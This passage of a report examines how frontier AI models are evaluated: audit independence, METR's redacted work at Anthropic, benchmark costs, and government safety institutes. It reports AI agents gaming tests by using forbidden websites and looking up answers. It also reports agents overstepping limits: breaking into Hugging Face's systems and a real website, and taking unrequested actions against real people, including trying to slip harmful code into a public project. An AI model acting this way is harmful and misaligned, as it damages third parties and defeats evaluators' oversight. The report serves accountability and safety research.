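Most outside assessments don't reach even the first level, because they use only public products and public information. No settled standards exist for the rest, and no body accredits the auditors or checks their work. Too few organisations have the expertise, and developers have little incentive to invite them. The top two levels also need technical methods that nobody has developed. To rule out deception, for instance, an auditor might have to confirm, without relying on the developer's word, that the model being tested is the one customers use.

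Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a change to the model or its software could make a sound finding misleading within days. They suggest that governments could require such audits when buying AI, especially for health or defence. A single benefits office has little influence over a large developer, but a national government might have much more if it made an audit a condition of every purchase.

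### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that evaluators with deep access can achieve a lot, though little of the result may reach the public. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

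METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

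The access revealed estimates that were missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one indicator. The public wording was defensible, but more reassuring than the private wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

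Readers can check very little of this for themselves. In a notice at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its summary harder to trust. The conclusion depends on METR's judgement, and nobody outside the two organisations can examine the evidence and interpret it differently.

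In late November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's worry is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. Still, full reports can be shared without being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give them to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

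METR's review terms have improved. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and some other private material, but METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review was published.

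Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up its veto and can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR's November report describes a broader right to remove any non-public information, perhaps because METR had begun that work two months before the announcement.

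Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement with METR is weakest on repeatability, because another team would need the same invitation to repeat METR's analysis.

### Payment, hiring and ownership

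Many outside evaluators have some financial connection to the companies they test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Google also pays its evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR and the British and American institutes had no financial ties to it and did not depend on it commercially. It made neither claim about Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, but said that none of the six had governance ties to it. Under the California report's definitions, such paid tests are second-party evaluations, even when a respected specialist carries them out.

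Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. Such terms stop a customer from making payment conditional on a favorable result, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset the customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard terms prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't say what these should be.

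Free use of a model is a smaller benefit, but more evaluators receive it. OpenAI gives credits to all its assessors and does not regard them as a financial incentive, because the assessors use them mainly for the tests. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. This seems fair, since nobody can test a model without running it, but it lets a developer make an evaluator's work much more expensive by withdrawing the credits.

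An evaluator can also answer doubts about its independence by specifying what a developer changed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked about the redactions. Sato, a METR staff member, replied that they covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions. That is more than most evaluators disclose, though readers still have to trust METR that the conclusions were unaffected.

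Hiring could also create conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and one who has just left may be slow to criticise former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. There is little public evidence on how often such conflicts occur, and OpenAI's and Google's survey answers cover money and governance, not their evaluators' past or future jobs. Because the field has so few specialists, a long waiting period would keep some of the best qualified people out of evaluation.

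Working inside a company may have a similar effect even without a job offer. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of inspectors placed in large banks by regulators. The comparison is useful but limited, because bank inspectors work for an authority that can compel the bank to answer, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

The rules on ownership are clearer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate, and the Illinois law forbids an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. Neither rule covers grants from a third organisation, such as the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 and to support independent testing. An evaluator could take such a grant without dealing with OpenAI and still rely on money that would shrink if OpenAI did badly.

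### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and may keep some models for internal use only. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was widely used within the company. Meta said that tests of Muse Spark finished before the model was widely used within Meta.

The timing of evaluations matters more as models become better at acting on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. METR investigated the agents' behavior after the break-in had become public. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a badly behaved model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to start work while a model is still in training.

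Unless there is an incident, outsiders rely mostly on what companies choose to tell them. OpenAI says that an automated monitor reads the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. People outside the company can't easily check how often the monitor misses such actions. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

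California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage risks, including those from internal use. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework may not reflect what a company actually does. The state's requirement to report on a particular model, including the role of outside evaluators, applies when the developer deploys it. A company that uses its most capable model only internally may therefore have to publish less about it than about a weaker model it sells.

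## Why is testing an AI system expensive?

The simplest way to test a model is to send it a list of questions and count the right answers. An agent, which works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, costs far more to test because it may read and write hundreds of pages before it succeeds or gives up. The computing cost of such a test is a multiplication:

computing cost = number of tasks × steps per task × price per step × number of repeats

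The evaluator also has to pay for grading, and sometimes for human experts and a secure place to run the test. For the most demanding tests, these can cost more than the computing.

### Tasks, steps and prices

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. At each step, an agent usually has to reprocess the record of its earlier steps, so a task with twice as many steps can cost more than twice as much.

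*EarthVerse* (August 2026) shows how the number of tasks, the tokens used per task and the price per token multiply to give the cost of a test. It is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring) that measures how well agents do scientific work on subjects such as natural hazards. Claude Fable 5 used an average of 161,600 tokens per task at $50 per million, or about $8.08 a task. The whole test cost $3,272, which implies about 405 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than twice as many tokens, but at $0.28 per million its test cost only $44. It scored 73.5, against 85 for Fable 5. These costs apply a single list price to every token, but providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the actual bills may have differed.

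The best-known accounting of such costs is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from the Princeton University project of the same name (HAL). The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, customer service and web browsing. Their 21,730 attempts, each a single try at one task, cost about $40,000 at the prices of 24 September 2025, or about $1.84 an attempt.

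Costs vary widely around the average. Running an agent through the cheapest of the nine benchmarks cost $13 on average, while the most expensive, in which agents use real websites, averaged over $450. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined. Opus 4.1 cost $15 for every million tokens it read, 150 times the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

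The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it should retry, also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs, reports that on the web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored 42%. An evaluator who wants to see a model at its best may have to pay for several combinations, since nobody knows in advance which will work. Kapoor and colleagues found that paying for more reasoning left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons.

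Later tests have cost more. *AutoformBench* (November 2026) asked nine models to turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The 3,069 attempts cost $125,606, or about $41 each. This one benchmark cost about $14,000 per model, compared with about $4,400 per model for all nine benchmarks in the Princeton project. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show how fast costs are rising, but the *AutoformBench* figure gives an idea of what a hard test of current models costs.

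Unsuccessful attempts accounted for 62% of the money spent on *AutoformBench*, partly because a stuck model can keep working, and adding to the bill, until it gives up or reaches a limit. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost $29,921, and the 66 that only one model solved cost another $35,757. An evaluator can't drop these tasks to save money, because they show where the models' abilities end.

### Grading the results

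Much of what AI agents produce is harder to mark than a mathematical proof, which a computer can check. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to find out whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 AI research papers from scratch. Running OpenAI's o1 model on one paper for 12 hours cost about $400 in model fees, or about $8,000 for all 20. Renting graphics chips for those 240 hours would add $360, at the $1.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes.

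The marking schemes contain 8,316 separate pass-or-fail items. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper, so Starace and colleagues gave most of the grading to another model, o3-mini. It cost $66 a paper at March 2025 prices, or $1,320 for all 20, and its marks matched those of human graders on about 83% of items. Using o1 instead raised agreement to 84% but cost $830 a paper, or $16,600 for the set, twice what it cost to run the agent. The cheaper grader was clearly better value, though it got about one item in six wrong.

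Writing each marking scheme also took several weeks and the help of one of the original paper's authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write the schemes well. In principle the schemes only have to be written once, but the code for nearly all the papers is online, so future models may learn the answers during training. The test would then need new papers and marking schemes.

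OpenAI also released a cheaper version that checks only whether the agent has written suitable code, without running it. This would cut the cost of running the agent to about $4,000 and the cost of grading to $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so the cheaper version gives only a rough idea of how an agent would do on the full one.

Even a correct mark can mislead if the agent cheated or the test is faulty. Starace and colleagues disqualified ten of 646 attempts because the agents had used forbidden websites. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up answers online. After paying for the attempts, they also found that one scaffold contained examples from the test, and they had to discard those results. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one customer-service benchmark. Catching such problems means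 searching the records of what agents did, and the Princeton records ran to 2.5 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search part of them and checked a sample by hand. This work will probably remain necessary, since UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

The table compares the four tests. The figure for *PaperBench* includes grading but not the hire of chips.

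| Test | Date | Cost of one attempt at one task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperBench* | March 2025 | $466 | $9,320 for one agent |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | September 2025 | $1.84 | About $40,000 for nine models |
| *EarthVerse* | August 2026 | $0.11 to $8.08 | $43 to $3,272 for one model |
| *AutoformBench* | November 2026 | $41 | $125,606 for nine models |

### Why one attempt is not enough

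Language models involve some randomness, so an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face cites results from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which the success rate could fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

If the agent had had a 60% chance on every task, with each attempt independent of the others, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6 to the power of eight). It actually did so on 25%, which means it was dependable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others. Testers can't tell which are which from a single attempt at each. A benefits office may therefore need repeated tests to learn whether staff can trust a tool with a known type of claim or whether it might go wrong on any claim.

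A score based on few tasks is also imprecise. If an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, its score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 46% to 74%. Repeating the same 50 tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from luck on each attempt. To reduce the rest, the evaluator needs more tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues generally ran each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark once. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000, and eight runs of *PaperBench* with one agent would cost about $75,000. Hugging Face compares such sums with the $50 million to $100 million it can cost to train a leading model. $320,000 is well under 1% of that, but few university departments could afford it.

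A smaller project can still be affordable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the median cost of running one agent on each of seven Princeton benchmarks, and the seven medians add up to about $800. Eight runs of the full set would cost about $6,300. The expense comes mainly from testing the newest models, comparing many models, or using the hardest tasks. One agent cost $2,829 to run on a single benchmark.

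Keeping results up to date adds to the cost. Princeton University's *HAL* page lists 26,597 attempts but says the team has paused adding new models. According to Hugging Face, the team wants to focus on reliability. That seems sensible for a small group, but people who want to compare the latest models will have to look elsewhere for now.

### Which tests can be shortened

Researchers have found ways to make question-and-answer tests much cheaper. HELM, a broad test that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their method gives every model a short test and saves the longer ones for the models near the top. Another team cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error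 of about 2%.

These cuts work because the questions overlap. A model that can solve one algebra problem can usually solve others like it, so the hundredth algebra problem adds little information. There are also thousands of questions to choose from, and each needs only a short answer.

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds in total, and each task requires a long attempt. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another. In the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that exactly the same agents passed any two tasks. A selection of tasks that ranks agents well with one scaffold may not do so with another.

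Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because a task that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail does little to separate good agents from bad ones. Under a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing. This is highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. It is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but falls to 0.09 at 10%.

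The filter removed 44 to 70% of tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. Hugging Face rounds this up to between 2 and 3.5 times. The shorter tests still ranked agents well. In the hardest trial, where the scaffolds had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, and in one set of trials even the best method explained only 54% of the variation.

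A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two products, but a public body also needs to know how often the product makes mistakes, because the better of the two may still be too inaccurate to use. The filter is even less suitable for testing dangerous abilities, because it discards the tasks that most agents fail, which are the ones where a new model might show an ability that no earlier model had. The filter also needs results from earlier agents, which a new test won't have. Some tests also have too few suitable tasks, including one of Ndzomga's eight tests, which had only four.

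Another approach is to stop testing once the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats tasks until the estimate is precise or stable enough. For an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten repeats, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which a rare success matters most. Stopping early seems better for safety testing than dropping hard tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces free software for doing this, says it is needed because good tests are becoming longer and more expensive while developers release models faster, leaving less time to test them.

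*EarlyEval* (2026) goes further and stops an attempt partway through, then predicts from the work so far whether the agent would have succeeded. That could save a lot of money on tests such as *AutoformBench*, where most of the spending goes on failed attempts. But a stopped agent might have succeeded later. AISI has found that fixed limits on computing can make leading agents, especially newer ones, look less capable than they are, and that raising the limits also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. If an evaluator is trying to show that a model can't do something dangerous, stopping attempts early could give false reassurance.

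Tests that involve training a model are the hardest to shorten. For example, to test a new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, researchers train it on each dataset at five different settings, for 12 hours each time. These 80 training runs take 960 hours on an expensive chip and cost about $2,400 at Hugging Face's prices. Each score requires a newly trained model, so the only way to save much is to test the design on fewer datasets or train it less thoroughly.

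Some tests of whether agents can do AI research are also expensive. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, a total of 1,800 hours on a graphics chip. Hugging Face estimates that running the full test once with OpenAI's o1-preview cost about $5,500.

### People, laboratories and software flaws

An agent's score means more if the evaluator knows how well a skilled person would do. For *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had machine-learning PhDs or were studying for one. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks. On three of those papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent had been ahead in the early hours, so a shorter and cheaper comparison would have given the opposite result. METR's RE-Bench, another test of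 research skills, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours of skilled work.

Some questions about AI need a trial with ordinary people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. Among the 153 participants, help from the models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about laboratory work than a model's score on a biology exam, but such a trial needs a laboratory, materials, supervisors and months of work. It is also slow. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

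Testing a model's hacking ability can require buying information about secret software flaws. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running any models. The flaws would also become less useful for testing as the software's makers found and fixed them.

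Canal said one leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the cost of buying them, but the model would be searching other people's systems for weaknesses.

Usage limits may prevent an evaluator from testing a model fully, even with enough money. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *PaperBench* but could not finish the tests because of Anthropic's limits. They worked for OpenAI, so money was probably not the obstacle.

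### A safe place to run the test

Evaluators who want to know what a model could do for an attacker often switch off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. If the model then acts outside the test, it can harm people who aren't involved in the test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened this way.

AISI had a similar problem the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a comparison of seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the people who run a public software project into accepting harmful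 code. One of them spotted it and refused. AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

AISI gives several reasons. The agents kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they couldn't finish it within the rules. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, but AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and says it doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

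AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the disruption lasted about two months. Staff reviewed all the runs, contacted the people affected and began checking past tests for similar behaviour. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, and several of its teams worked on security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the first phase of this work had by then allowed most testing to resume. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. It has not published the cost of the disruption, and a full figure would have to account for the tests that staff could not run during that time.

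A specialist company can make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI describes a test that Irregular ran in which the models were supposed to have no internet access but got it through a configuration error. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the site. Irregular paused its tests and began repairs and an audit.

Cutting agents off from the internet would prevent most such accidents but make the tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. An evaluator can instead build a convincing imitation of the internet, restrict what an agent can reach on the real one, or pay for close monitoring. All of these take skilled work, and a small evaluator may be able to afford to run a model but not to contain it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulated tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software projects without permission.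 Because the tests were simulated, they put no real project at risk.

These precautions matter much less for a tool like the one in the benefits office, which can't act on the outside world. They would matter more if the office tested an agent that could send letters or change payments, because a mistake during the test could affect a real claimant.

### Falling prices

There is a good argument that these high costs are temporary. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various benchmarks, such as matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year. If prices fell that fast for every model in the Princeton project, its $40,000 test would cost between $44 and $4,400 a year later.

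But this is the price of repeating an old result with a newer, cheaper model. Safety testers mostly want to know about the newest models, whose prices have fallen much more slowly. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the Princeton project, cost $75 per million output tokens in September 2025. Claude Fable 5 had a list price of $50, a third less, when it was tested on *EarthVerse* about a year later. An evaluator can easily lose that saving by giving the newer model harder tasks and more time to work on them.

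Old tests also become less useful as they become cheaper. The Princeton team has declared one of its nine benchmarks solved, so running it on a new model would reveal little. In a short talk, Cottier gave a rough estimate that thorough and timely testing of new abilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. This seems reasonable, given that running a single hard benchmark on nine models without repeats cost $125,606.

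Cottier also sees falling prices as a reason to pay for early tests. An ability that only the most expensive model has today may be available to almost anyone in a year or two. If nobody pays to discover a dangerous ability while it is still expensive to use, governments and companies will have less time to prepare before it becomes cheap.

The outlook is somewhat better for public bodies. They often buy products built on older or smaller models, which should keep getting cheaper to run. They could also reuse existing results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) collects about 230,000 shared evaluations and estimates that running them would cost $221,000 to $368,000. Cheaper computing will do less to reduce the other costs of a local test. If a tool summarizes claimants' letters, for example, someone who knows the benefit rules still has to compare a letter with its summary and decide whether the summary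 left out anything important.

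## How far can governments' own institutes test frontier models?

A government can pay for tests that most universities and small evaluators can't afford, and its experts can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff can examine a model before its public release only if the developer agrees, and in autumn 2026 the White House asked two American developers to stop allowing this. The institute also does little work on the tools that councils and hospitals buy.

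### What happens in a test before release

Like a private evaluator, an institute has to agree terms with the developer before it can test an unreleased model. In Britain developers take part voluntarily, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to MPs by Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI. Some agreements cover more than one model. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and it also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The access can be quite deep. For Claude Opus 4.7, the institute could read the model's full written reasoning.

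The testers concentrate on a few severe risks. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. For example, a tester might ask a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, then try to get round the safeguards that should make it refuse.

For one hacking test, UK AISI built a simulated computer network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This proves that the model can take over the network, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The institute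 can learn more by comparing many models over time. It found that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September in *Artificial intelligence update*.

In March Narayan (2026) said that UK AISI had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Outsiders mostly have to take this on trust, because they see only part of the institute's work. It published its hacking tests of GPT-5.5, but its first broad report gave aggregated results for more than 30 models, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. When an MP asked in January which developers had given the institute early access to their newest models, Narayan (2026) replied that the government doesn't give a running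 commentary on such tests. A council that wants to buy an AI product may therefore be unable to find out whether the institute has tested the model inside it.

If a model does badly in a test, the institute can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it can't delay the release. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including that there is no legal right to test a model, no duty on developers to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee's MPs also point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company considers its model safer than the government does.

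### Staff, money and legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the 2025 estimate of the field's size, the institute had only 50 people. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has managed to recruit its staff despite paying less than private companies.

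The institute's budget is harder to establish. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson described it as the best-funded institute of its kind in the world. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* put new spending at £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million. But that money covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, and the announcement doesn't give the institute's share.

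The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Canada's institute started in 2024 with C$50 million for five years. The table shows where these institutes and some others sit in government, and whether they can make a developer hand over a model.

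| Institute | Where it sits | Can it require access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal innovation department | No |
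| Japan AI Safety Institute | State agency for information technology | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Public electronics research institute | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University research centre | No |

Unlike the others, the EU AI Office enforces a law. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

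The EU's AI Act lets a developer release a model without the AI Office's approval. The office can evaluate a model only to check whether the developer has followed the rules, when its documents leave that in doubt, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It also needs staff who can carry out evaluations. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them deal with matters such as research funding and industrial policy.

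The institutes don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. UK AISI has since found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A government without special access could therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. That would help it prepare for attacks by people using open-weight models, but it would have no warning about the newest closed models.

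Institutes can also share the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several institutes have tested models together, including how well safeguards work in languages other than English. But they can share findings about an unreleased model only if at least one of them has access to it, and most of the leading developers are American.

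### The American executive order

In May 2026 NIST announced that a task force from several agencies would test leading models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the main role to the security agencies.

The order deals with models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the process. A small group of national security officials sets secret tests and a secret threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Officials then ask the developer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before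 sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

The Federation mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres check the tests and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. These centres take no money from AI developers, which is an advantage over many private evaluators. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the officials whose work they were checking than of the companies.

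Others objected to the secrecy. Semafor reported that officials briefed invited companies on the testing framework but kept the document private, and that people in the industry worried companies left out would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September prominent groups on the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an enemy could learn from them what American officials fear most. But it is much harder to justify keeping companies from learning what would make them trusted partners.

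The order may also have reduced what the public learns from CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. They expected CAISI to keep testing models for the government, but it was no longer clear whether CAISI could publish the results.

The word "voluntary" also needs qualification. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using the company's latest models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the reasons included national security and a disagreement over a possible way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because partial compliance would have been so awkward. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.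 Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI decided to release the model in stages.

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions could cost the United States its lead. By August officials had a programme called Gold Eagle to carry out the order, and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes it as working almost like a gate that models had to pass through. That seems fair, because a developer can refuse the tests but knows that the same government can order it to withdraw a product.

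### The dispute over who tests first

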